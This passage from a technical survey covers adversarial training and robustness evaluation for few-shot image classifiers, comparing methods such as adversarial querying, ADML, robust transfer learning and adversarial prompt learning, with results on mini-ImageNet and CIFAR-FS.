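The loop uses two gradients. The attack in step 3 uses the gradient with respect to the query's pixels, which passes back through the adapted network only. Perturbing a query doesn't change the support set, so θ′ stays the same for all n attack steps and the model adapts only once. Step 4 uses the gradient with respect to the shared parameters, which also passes back through the adaptation procedure.

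### Differentiating through a maximum

Holding δ fixed in step 4 looks like an error. The worst perturbation depends on the parameters, so a change in θ also changes which δ is worst, and the calculation ignores this. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, shows when ignoring it is correct. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss and φ(θ) its maximum over the permitted δ. Suppose that the permitted set is closed and bounded, that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

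$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

This is easy to check in the linear example. The worst-case margin is w·x − ε‖w‖₁, and its gradient with respect to w is x − ε sign(w) = (0.4, 0.3). Differentiating w·(x + δ*) with δ* held at (−0.1, 0.1) gives x + δ*, which is also (0.4, 0.3). The two gradients match because a small change in w leaves the worst perturbation at the same corner. The same argument applies to a model that adapts, provided the adaptation procedure is smooth, because the permitted perturbations of a query do not depend on θ.

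Training departs from these conditions in several ways. Most networks contain units with a kink, where the gradient does not exist. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training practically never lands on one. Stopping PGD early matters more. In the linear example, the gradient after two steps would be (0.42, 0.28) instead of (0.40, 0.30), but the error in a deep network is not guaranteed to be this small. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal perturbation can give a useless direction, or even a gradient of zero. This could happen when the network still classifies an image correctly and confidently at the end of the attack. The image's loss is then close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the update, although a few more steps might have found a perturbation that fools the network.

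Mądry and his co-authors answer that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it. The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to that region, and the update makes progress against such an attacker, though it may not help against worse perturbations elsewhere.

Ties between perturbations cause a subtler problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary of the theorem that the gradient at any one worst perturbation gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre et al. (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, refuted this with a counterexample. A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a model has two parameters and the attacker two options, with these losses:

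$$g(\theta,\text{left})=1+2\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad g(\theta,\text{right})=1-\theta_1+\theta_2$$

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1, so either option is a worst perturbation. If the attack returns "left", the gradient is (2, 1), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to θ = (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under "left" falls to 0.5, but the loss under "right" rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller step also increases it, but by less. Lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced both losses, but finding that direction requires knowing about both perturbations.

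Exact ties are presumably rare in a deep network, but near-ties also cause trouble when steps have a finite size, and the tightly clustered maxima that Mądry et al. observed suggest that near-ties are common. Latorre et al. propose computing several adversarial examples per image and choosing an update direction that accounts for all of them. On CIFAR-10, this method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, and training was more stable. But PGD did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a very common design, and Latorre et al. write that current theory cannot explain why. The evidence for PGD is thus mainly experimental, such as the steady fall in adversarial loss that Mądry et al. recorded during training.

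### Counting the cost

For a model with a single task, an attack of n steps multiplies the number of gradient computations by n + 1. For a model that adapts, the multiplier applies only to the queries, so the relative increase can be much smaller. Take MAML with ten fine-tuning steps per task, the number that Goldblum and colleagues use, and a seven-step attack. Without an attack, each task needs ten gradient computations on the support set and one on the queries. The attack adds seven, for a total of 18 instead of 11. (This is only a rough guide, because the final gradient passes back through all ten fine-tuning steps and so costs more than the others.)

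Attacking the support set as well adds a loop inside the adaptation. If the developer computes new perturbations of the support images before each of the ten fine-tuning steps, each task takes 70 more gradient computations, for a total of 88.

Goldblum et al. timed three methods on four graphics cards. The figures below are in minutes per epoch (a fixed amount of training).

| | Clean queries | Attacked queries | Ratio |
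|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| R2-D2 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| MetaOptNet | 19.5 | 92.6 | 4.7 |

All three ratios are below the eightfold increase that a seven-step attack would cause if all the training time went to computing query gradients. Even so, training MetaOptNet for 60 epochs took about 93 hours with attacks and 20 without.

A developer can save computation on the attack or on the adaptation. Wang and colleagues tried both with MAML, at the small budget of 2/255. Plain MAML took 42 minutes per epoch. Adding attacks on the queries raised this to 54 minutes with ten-step attacks, but only to 44 with one-step attacks. Keeping the ten-step attack but adapting only the last layer took 36 minutes, less than plain MAML. Neither method changed robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, though adapting only the last layer lowered clean accuracy by more than three.

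R2-D2 and ProtoNet adapt with a formula instead of a series of fine-tuning steps, so training does not have to store the intermediate networks or differentiate back through them.

Another shortcut, "free" adversarial training, computes the gradients for both the input and the weights in one backward pass. It repeats each batch several times, updating the perturbation and the weights together each time. This suits a single-task model better than a meta-learner, because changing a meta-learner's shared weights also changes the adapted classifier, so the model would have to adapt again at each repetition.

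Researchers have continued to look for attacks that need less computation, but mostly for single tasks. Kumano (2026) sorts the work into methods that approximate the multi-step computation, methods that take fewer steps, and methods that begin with ordinary training and add adversarial training only at the end.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step attacks are the most tempting way to save computation, and the riskiest. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8 pixel levels. It classified 90.3% of clean images correctly, 95.1% of images under an FGSM attack, and none under PGD. Since accuracy was higher under FGSM than on clean images, FGSM had clearly stopped working as an attack on this network.

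Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one network during such a collapse. Until about the 23rd pass through the training data, FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

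FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear throughout the permitted region, and training can make it nonlinear. For example, the loss along the gradient direction might be 0.2 at the original image, 2.0 halfway to the edge of the budget and 0.1 at the edge. FGSM's single full-sized step skips the peak and lands at the edge, where the loss is lowest, so the model appears robust. PGD, with its smaller steps, would stop near the peak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss is by the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The two gradients are parallel in a linear model, but in their network the alignment dropped sharply at the moment of collapse.

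Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point seemed to prevent the collapse. With a budget of 8/255, one-step training reached 0.00% robust accuracy from a zero start and 44.01% from a random start. A somewhat longer step of 10/255 raised this to 46.06%, but the collapse returned with a step of 16/255. They reported training a robust CIFAR-10 network in six minutes, compared with 80 hours in earlier work with PGD. Much of that difference came from general techniques for fast training. When they applied the same techniques to seven-step PGD, it took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%, while the best one-step run took 12 minutes. In this fairer comparison, one-step training took less than a fifth of the time, and its robust accuracy was about four and a half points lower.

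The random start only partly prevented the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. They showed that a random start followed by a step and a projection helps because it produces a shorter perturbation on average, for which the linear approximation is more accurate, and not because of the randomness itself. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 gave almost the same robust accuracy as the random start, 45.35% against 45.60%, when they stopped training before any collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only postponed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

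Other remedies address the loss of linearity more directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty when nearby gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets, but computing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which uses up some of the time saved. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps the one-step attack but switches to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins, after which the network recovers. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews further variants, including one that starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier passes through the data. Reusing perturbations may be less useful in meta-learning, where the same image of a fox can appear with badgers in one task and wolves in the next, with a different classifier each time.

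Wang and colleagues' success with one-step attacks in few-shot learning is weak evidence for what would happen at a budget of 8/255. They used a budget of 2/255, which is well within the range where one-step attacks work on CIFAR-10. They did test their model against ten-step PGD, which would have exposed a complete collapse. A developer who uses one-step attacks can detect a collapse by regularly running PGD on a few held-out tasks.

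### Measuring robustness

The attack used for testing should be stronger than the one used for training, with more steps and several random starts. An image then counts as correctly classified only if every attempt fails. On handwritten digits, the robust network of Mądry and colleagues was 93.2% accurate against forty steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% accurate against a hundred steps from twenty starts.

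A weak attack can also distort comparisons between methods. Goldblum and colleagues compared an R2-D2 model trained on attacked queries with one whose features came from ordinary adversarial training on all the training classes. On 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, the first model scored 31.5% and the second 25.3% against 20-step PGD with one start. With 20 random starts, the scores fell to 30.3% and 19.8%, widening the gap from about six points to more than ten.

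With a model that adapts, the tester has to build the classifier for each test task first and then compute the attack on that classifier, including its prototypes, its fitted last layer or the demonstrations in its prompt. A transferred attack generally overstates robustness. In this kind of attack, the tester saves time by attacking the original network, with its outputs for the 64 training classes, and passing the resulting images to the adapted model.

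Even a long attack on the right classifier fails if adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help the attack find them. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident. With a budget of ε = 0.3, the linear classifier from before has a worst-case margin of 0.8 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.1, so an adversarial example exists, and PGD finds it. Multiplying both weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction and every adversarial example unchanged, but raises the margin on the original input to 800. The gradient of the logistic loss then contains the factor 1/(1 + e⁸⁰⁰), which a computer rounds to zero. PGD from a zero start therefore never moves, and the classifier appears to be robust.

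AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks designed to catch such cases with little tuning by the tester. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual classification loss. The other uses the gap between the correct class's output and the highest wrong one, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest outputs, so multiplying all outputs by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The rescaled loss needs at least three classes and its targeted form needs four, so both can be used on 5-way tasks but not on two-class ones.

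AutoAttack was designed for fixed classifiers that give the same output each time, so a tester still has to apply it to the adapted model and look for other signs of masking. One sign is a one-step attack that does more damage than PGD. Another is a transferred attack that does more damage than a direct one, because the direct attack has more information and should be stronger. Goldblum and his co-authors ran this second check on their R2-D2 model with 5-shot tasks made from small CIFAR images. The model scored 59.7% against attacks computed on another network and 44.8% against direct PGD, so the direct attack did more damage, as one would expect without masking.

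Accuracy should also fall to chance when the budget is large enough. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which could only happen if the attack had failed.

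## Few-shot learners trained on attacked queries

A few-shot learner that has met no attacks in training has no defence against them. Goldblum and colleagues trained ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet in the ordinary way, let them adapt to 5-way 5-shot tasks with held-out classes, and attacked the queries with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. They used mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, a few-shot dataset made from the 100 classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100. All three models had 0.00% robust accuracy on both datasets, although their clean accuracy was high:

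| Clean accuracy | Mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 70.23% | 79.66% |
| R2-D2 | 73.02% | 82.81% |
| MetaOptNet | 78.12% | 84.11% |

Random guessing would score 20%, so a score of zero means that the attack caused the model to misclassify practically every query. MetaOptNet's failure is the most surprising, because its support vector machine is meant to leave a wide margin between classes. But that margin is between feature vectors, and in an ordinary network a tiny change to the pixels can move the feature vector a long way.

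The fix that takes the least computation would leave meta-training alone and add adversarial training during adaptation, on the biologist's 25 photographs. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with an ordinary MAML model, which can change all its layers as it adapts. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%. The method worked better on the handwritten characters of Omniglot, where robust accuracy rose from 82.28% to 87.94%, but those tasks are so easy that the model resisted most attacks even without adversarial training.

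Another defence is to clean up the queries before classification. DefenseGAN, for example, replaces each picture with the closest one that a generative network can produce. On CIFAR-FS this gave R2-D2 a robust accuracy of 28.05%, but clean accuracy dropped from 82.81% to 35.15%, even though the generative network had trained on all 100 classes, including those in the test tasks.

### ADML and its crossed updates

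Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, made the first attempt to build robustness into meta-training itself. Their method, ADML, extends MAML. For each training task it adapts the shared parameters θ twice, once to the clean support images and once to attacked versions of them:

$$\theta'_{c}=\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta;\,S_{\text{clean}}),\qquad \theta'_{a}=\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta;\,S_{\text{attacked}})$$

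It then tests each adapted model on the other kind of query. The meta-update lowers the loss of θ′ₐ on clean queries and the loss of θ′_c on attacked ones. Yin and colleagues compare this to arm-wrestling, because adaptation pulls the parameters towards one kind of input and the meta-update pulls them towards the other. Training should then settle on a starting point that suits both.

In the first results, on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, ADML's accuracy fell only from 59.38% on clean queries to 57.03% on attacked ones. Ordinary MAML fell from 61.45% to 36.65% under the same attack. A simpler baseline, which mixed clean and attacked images at both stages without crossing them, fell from 57.13% to 41.65%.

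However, Yin and colleagues used only FGSM, the one-step attack, for both training and testing, and some of their figures suggest that it was a poor test. After adapting to attacked support images, the simpler baseline classified 52.07% of attacked queries correctly but only 43.21% of clean ones, so the attack raised accuracy by about nine points. A likely reason is that FGSM computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation may contain a clue to the class, which a model can learn from attacked support images. ADML's scores showed no such reversal at the budget used in training.

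Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented ADML and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Its robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet was 18.49%, slightly worse than always giving the same answer. The stronger attack may not explain the whole fall from 57%. Yin and colleagues gave their budget as ε = 2 without stating the pixel scale, so the two budgets may differ.

### Adversarial querying

Adversarial querying uses one of ADML's two losses, the one computed on attacked queries after the model has adapted to clean images. Goldblum and colleagues dropped the other loss, replaced FGSM with seven-step PGD, and extended the idea to methods other than MAML. The table gives results for 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks under the same 20-step attack. All rows except ADML use R2-D2's network and ridge-regression last layer.

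| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-training | 73.02% | 0.00% |
| ADML | 47.75% | 18.49% |
| Adversarially trained feature network | 39.13% | 25.33% |
| Adversarial querying | 57.87% | 31.52% |

Adversarial querying did much better than both alternatives on clean and attacked queries. Still, the biologist's model would misclassify two out of three attacked photographs, and its clean accuracy would be 15 points lower than with ordinary meta-training.

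The third row shows robust transfer learning, in which the model is adversarially trained on all 64 training classes at once and R2-D2's last layer is attached afterwards. This model has the same architecture as the one in the fourth row and adapts in the same way, so the six-point gap between them comes from how the features were trained. Other methods showed similar gaps. ProtoNet's robust accuracy was 22.31% with transfer and 27.99% with adversarial querying, and MetaOptNet's was 22.45% and 28.08%. R2-D2's gap was larger on CIFAR-FS, at more than eleven points (33.33% against 44.80%).

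With one support image per class, mini-ImageNet was so hard that the results barely separated the methods. R2-D2 scored 20.59% with adversarial querying and 17.72% with transfer, but ProtoNet did slightly better with transfer (18.06%) than with adversarial querying (17.69%). A classifier that always outputs the same class would beat three of these four scores.

The choice of last layer also affects robustness. MetaOptNet normally uses a larger network than R2-D2 and is more accurate on clean images, but it was less robust after adversarial querying. When Goldblum and colleagues gave it R2-D2's network, its robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet fell further, to 24.68%, compared with 31.52% for R2-D2. They conclude that R2-D2's ridge regression may suit robust few-shot learning better than MetaOptNet's support vector machine, but they do not explain why.

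MAML, by contrast, was more accurate when fewer of its layers adapted. With adversarial querying, it reached 33.45% clean and 23.07% robust accuracy when all layers adapted, and 40.06% and 25.15% when only the last layer did. Earlier work on transfer learning had found that much of a network's robustness lies in its early layers, and that retraining those layers on clean images reduces that robustness.

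### Why attacking the query is enough

Adversarial querying leaves the support images clean, as the biologist's photographs will be at deployment. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether attacking the support images too would help. They trained three versions of MAML and fine-tuned each on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, both normally and adversarially with seven-step PGD. The figures are robust accuracies.

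| Attacks during meta-training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 1.55% |
| Queries only | 23.07% | 23.29% |
| Queries and support images | 22.55% | 23.03% |

The extra attacks did not improve the results. The table is weak evidence on its own, because all the robust models score within about three points of the 20% they would get by always giving the same answer, which leaves little room for differences between them.

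On Omniglot, attacking only the queries during training gave 95.85% robust accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Attacking the support images too gave 77.73%, below the 82.28% of a MAML model trained without attacks. With adversarial fine-tuning, the model trained on attacked support images reached 95.65%. It had apparently learned to adapt from attacked images and no longer adapted well from clean ones. A developer who attacks the support images in training may therefore force every later user to attack theirs during fine-tuning, with no gain in robustness.

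Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own version of MAML, on 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks at a budget of 2/255. They attacked only the queries during meta-training, then compared ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning on new tasks. Adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. A second model, trained with attacks at both stages, had nearly the same robust accuracy as the first at every test budget up to 10/255.

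Wang and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the network. They searched for the change to a picture that most activates a chosen neuron. In robust networks such changes tend to have recognisable outlines and colours, whereas in ordinary networks they look like noise. Both robust versions of MAML produced recognisable outlines, ordinary MAML did not, and the resulting pictures hardly changed when the model adapted to clean images. This fits the idea that the robustness is in the shared features and survives adaptation. However, it is only an illustration, because they show results for randomly selected neurons and do not measure the effect across the network.

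Clean adaptation relies on support images that have not been tampered with. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the separate threat of an attacker who can poison them.

### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial querying gives clean queries no weight in training, and the resulting model has lower clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared adversarial querying with their weighted objective (γ_out = 0.2) on 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, using MAML with a four-layer network. They tested every model with ten-step PGD at 2/255.

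| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% |
| Weighted loss | 40.9% | 22.9% |

Compared with adversarial querying, the weighted loss lowers robust accuracy by two points and raises clean accuracy by eleven. If a fraction q of queries is attacked, overall accuracy is 29.6(1 − q) + 24.9q for adversarial querying and 40.9(1 − q) + 22.9q for the weighted loss. These are equal at q ≈ 0.85, so adversarial querying is better only if attacks are expected on more than 85% of queries, or if errors under attack matter much more than ordinary ones.

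Goldblum and colleagues tried a different way to balance clean and robust accuracy, using the TRADES loss on the queries. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet at 8/255, a moderate weight on robustness raised R2-D2's robust accuracy from 31.52% to 32.30% but lowered its clean accuracy by more than six points. Doubling that weight reduced both, to 34.29% clean and 22.04% robust accuracy.

Contrastive learning was a more promising approach. It makes two altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping or rotating it, and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different pictures apart. Wang and colleagues treated the attacked version of a picture as another altered copy, so training pulls its features back towards those of the original and directly counteracts the attack.

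The contrastive version reached 38.60% clean accuracy, nine points above adversarial querying, and 26.81% robust accuracy, about two points above it. But it differs from adversarial querying in several other ways, and the paper's intermediate results show how much each change contributed. All of these versions except the first use TRADES.

| Version of the weighted loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
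| Attacked loss on the correct label, one-step attacks | 40.82% | 23.04% |
| TRADES | 39.06% | 23.56% |
| TRADES and extra unlabelled images | 37.1% | 25.51% |
| TRADES, extra images and contrastive learning | 38.60% | 26.81% |

The largest gain in robust accuracy, about two points, came with the extra images. Wang and colleagues took these from the full ImageNet collection, using as many as mini-ImageNet contains. Contrastive learning added 1.3 points of robust accuracy and 1.5 points of clean accuracy. Adversarial querying did not use the extra images, so the headline comparison is partly between different amounts of data.

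Wang and colleagues used a budget of 2/255 on mini-ImageNet, a quarter of the usual 8/255, so their 26.81% on 1-shot tasks is not directly comparable with the 20.59% that R2-D2 scored at the larger budget. On CIFAR-FS they used 8/255, and the pattern across methods was similar to that on mini-ImageNet. With five support images per class, adversarial querying had 52.32% clean and 33.96% robust accuracy, the weighted loss had 57.18% and 32.62%, and the contrastive version had 57.95% and 35.30%.

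None of these comes near the 69.25% clean and 44.80% robust accuracy that Goldblum and colleagues reported for R2-D2 with plain adversarial querying on the same dataset. They tested with twenty steps of PGD at the same budget, so their attack was probably the stronger of the two. The networks differ, and training details may too, but the gap of more than nine points suggests that changing how the model adapts can matter more than refining MAML's loss.

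### Whether meta-learning is needed

Adversarial querying beat robust transfer learning in nearly every comparison that Goldblum and colleagues ran. But their transfer models had low accuracy even without an attacker (39.13% for R2-D2 and 31.14% for ProtoNet). A better transfer method might have matched adversarial querying.

In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) ran ordinary adversarial training on all the training classes, froze the feature network, and fitted only a new last layer to the clean support images. For that layer, they tried a plain linear classifier and what they call a calibrated nearest centroid.

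The second is close to ProtoNet's class average, with a correction for unlucky photographs. Suppose the biologist has one picture of a fox, taken from behind. Its features, z, represent foxes badly. The method finds the two training classes whose average features, b₁ and b₂, are closest to z, and takes the mean of all three:

$$\mu_{\text{fox}}=\frac{z+b_1+b_2}{3}$$

If the two nearest classes are kinds of dog, the centroid moves from this photograph towards dog-like animals in general. With five photographs, the method does this for each one and averages the results. The method gives each query the label of the centroid whose direction is closest to the query's own.

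Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained the same networks with adversarial querying and used the same attack as before, 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks.

| Network | Adversarial querying | Transfer, linear | Transfer, calibrated centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 32.18% | 30.63% | 33.41% |
| WRN-28-10 | 33.62% | 32.29% | 35.40% |
| WRN-50-2 | 33.62% | 30.52% | 36.06% |
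| DenseNet121 | 17.77% | 27.89% | 32.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 16.69% | 27.11% | 33.87% |

With a linear last layer, transfer came within about three points of adversarial querying on the first three networks, and with the calibrated centroid it did better. Transfer also had higher clean accuracy, by almost eight points on WRN-28-10. On the two DenseNets, adversarial querying scored below 20%, so its training had probably gone wrong. Subramanya and Pirsiavash found it hard to scale up meta-learning combined with PGD, which is a practical argument for transfer.

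On WRN-28-10, adversarial querying and ordinary adversarial training took similar total time, about 100 and 90 hours respectively. Each epoch of adversarial querying took 1.7 hours, compared with 0.36 hours for ordinary adversarial training, but it ran for 60 epochs instead of 250.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash's use of weight averaging weakens the case against meta-learning. During adversarial training, they kept a running average of the feature network's weights and used that average for the new tasks. Without it, ResNet18 scored 27.96% with the linear layer and 30.42% with the calibrated centroid, both below the 32.18% of adversarial querying. They describe weight averaging only as part of their own method, but it isn't specific to transfer learning. A meta-learner could also average its weights and might gain as much.

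Subramanya and Pirsiavash also compare their method with a relatively weak baseline. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, they report 39.13% robust accuracy for their method and 34.24% for adversarial querying, both with ResNet18. Goldblum and colleagues had already published 44.80% for adversarial querying with R2-D2, against an attack with the same budget and number of steps, so by that standard meta-learning was still ahead on CIFAR-FS.

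The transfer method did better than MAML. On 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks at 2/255, using the same four-layer network as Wang and colleagues, it reached 30.77%, compared with 26.81% for their contrastive version. It also needed no extra images. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks at 8/255, it reached 39.09%, compared with 35.30%. The contrastive version led only on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, by about one point.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash also tried training the last layer on attacked support images. Robust accuracy on 1-shot tasks fell from 19.56% to about 19%. Adversarial training during adaptation therefore did not help in transfer learning, just as it had not helped in meta-learning.

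A model with robust features can still lose robustness in its last layer. An earlier few-shot method fits the last layer to extra training examples, which it creates by sampling feature vectors around each new class. On an adversarially trained ResNet18, this raised clean accuracy on 1-shot tasks from 42.63% to 44.73% compared with the linear layer, but cut robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks from 30.63% to 19.49%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the many added clean examples bias the classifier, leaving too little margin against attacks.

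Because the feature network trains in the usual way, a developer can swap in other single-task defences. One of them, interval bound propagation, gives a guarantee instead of a test result. It replaces each pixel value with the range that the budget allows, then calculates the range of possible values at every layer up to the output. If the correct class has the highest score for all values in the output ranges, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks at 8/255, a model trained this way had 37.72% clean accuracy, 28.12% accuracy under PGD and 23.25% guaranteed accuracy. Its true robust accuracy on these tests is therefore between 23.25% and 28.12%. Such guarantees are rare in few-shot learning, but the guaranteed accuracy here is only three percentage points higher than that of a model that always gives the same answer.

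Later work has moved towards using both kinds of training. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations*, criticise earlier methods for depending on many sampled tasks. Their alternative includes a "feature purifier", a component that also cleans the features of attacked images after training.

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, argue that meta-learning and transfer complement each other. Meta-learning trains a model to judge whether images look alike, as a ProtoNet does on every task, while transfer trains it to recognise the named training classes, as in ordinary classification. The two produce different kinds of boundaries between classes, with different weaknesses. The method trains a branch of the network for each approach,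 regularly merges the parameters of both branches into a single model, and returns the merged parameters to each branch. If this analysis is right, using only one approach gives up part of the available robustness.

### Robust few-shot accuracy today

The results so far date from 2024 or earlier, most of them from 2019 to 2022. On 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, under 20-step PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 31.52% with the original adversarial querying to 36.06% with the calibrated centroid and a much larger network. On CIFAR-FS, the highest robust accuracy Goldblum and colleagues report is 46.54%, for R2-D2 trained with TRADES on the queries.

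These numbers are best taken as a minimum for the current record. Dong and colleagues claimed in 2022 to outperform earlier methods significantly on two standard benchmarks, and Dong, Koniusz and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results in 2024. *Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (2021) halves the number of training epochs that need attacks and reports a gain of 2.88 points of robust accuracy for MetaOptNet on 5-shot mini-ImageNet. Adding that gain to the 28.08% that Goldblum and colleagues had published for the model would give about 31%, no more than R2-D2 had already achieved.

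Comparisons with newer work are harder because the tests have changed. In *ANROT-HELANet*, Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025) claim resilience to perturbations up to ε = 0.30. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, that would be about 76 levels, more than nine times the usual budget and over half of the 0.5 that lets an attacker turn every picture grey. The abstract gives neither the attack used nor the accuracy under it. One-step attacks have often made defences look stronger than they were, so this claim should carry little weight until tests with strong attacks confirm it.

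Much recent research starts from CLIP or similar models, which were trained on enormous collections of captioned images. Developers keep most of the model fixed and use the few labelled examples to adjust its prompt, a small set of inputs that steers it. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this with attacked images on 11 datasets. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) improved on it by an average of 3.29 points with 16 examples per class, and did better on 10 of the 11 datasets. That comparison was made with AutoAttack, a harder test than the PGD attacks used for most older few-shot figures.

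The summary score in *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), averaged over 11 datasets, still depends heavily on the number of examples, rising from 19.96% with one per class to 24.78% with four and 30.11% with sixteen. These scores are not directly comparable with the 36% from 2022, because the older tasks have five classes, while the newer ones cover all the classes of a dataset at once. ImageNet alone has a thousand classes, so random guessing would be right far less often on the newer tasks.

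A related task is to detect defective products after seeing a few normal ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses 20-step PGD with the usual budget of 8/255 and measures success by AUROC, the probability that a random defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Attacks lowered the AUROC of ordinary few-shot adaptation from over 75% to between 21% and 34%, so the detector mostly ranked normal items as more suspicious than defective ones. With four normal examples, a defence brought AUROC back to 76.2% on one dataset, but only to 61.8% and 59.4% on two others.

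### How new the test tasks are

Mini-ImageNet's training and test classes come from the same source, so features such as fur, wheels and leaves are useful for both. A network that has learned to detect fur robustly in dogs can probably do so in foxes too.

Results on two other datasets that Subramanya and Pirsiavash used are mixed on whether robustness is higher when the test classes resemble the training classes. CUB contains only birds, 200 species in all, so its training and test classes are closely related. With ResNet18 and the calibrated centroid, robust accuracy on 5-shot CUB tasks was 44.33%, eleven points higher than on mini-ImageNet. Similarity may explain the gain, though clean accuracy was also ten points higher. Robust accuracy was about the same, 44.64%, on TieredImageNet, where the classes are divided by broad category to keep close relatives of the training classes out of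 the test tasks. TieredImageNet has 351 training classes, compared with 64 in mini-ImageNet, and the greater variety may have made up for the lower similarity, but the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

The calibrated centroid could be especially sensitive to the distance between the new task and the training classes. With a single support image, two thirds of each centroid comes from training classes. This helps when the centroid for the biologist's fox includes features from dogs. If the new task were to sort X-ray images, even the nearest training classes might have no relevant features, and including them could pull the centroids of different classes together.

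Few of these studies tested robustness across datasets. Goldblum et al. and Wang et al. always trained and tested within one dataset, as did Subramanya and Pirsiavash in their main comparisons. Dong et al. claim that their features also transfer to attacked images from other domains. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* includes tests in which the prompt is adapted to ImageNet and the model then classifies images from other datasets.

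*Learning What Not to Learn* adjusts its prompts on 16 images of each ImageNet class, then tests them on four variants of ImageNet, including one made of sketches. Its reported accuracy of 41.34% is the highest of the methods it compares, but it describes its robustness only as competitive. The variants keep ImageNet's class names but change the style of the pictures, whereas mini-ImageNet's test tasks introduce new classes in the same style. A biologist identifying unfamiliar species in night-time infrared pictures would need a model that stays robust when both the classes and the style change.

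## Reusing the robustness of a pretrained network

Meta-learning spreads adversarial training over thousands of small practice tasks. A developer can instead do adversarial training once, on a large source task such as sorting photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes, and then reuse the network for each new target task. Subramanya and Pirsiavash's few-shot method worked this way and roughly matched adversarial querying. Outside few-shot learning, reusing a network is the more natural approach because most developers start from one that somebody else has trained.

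How much robustness transfers to the target task depends on which layers the developer retrains and how closely the new images resemble those used in pretraining.

### A new last layer on frozen features

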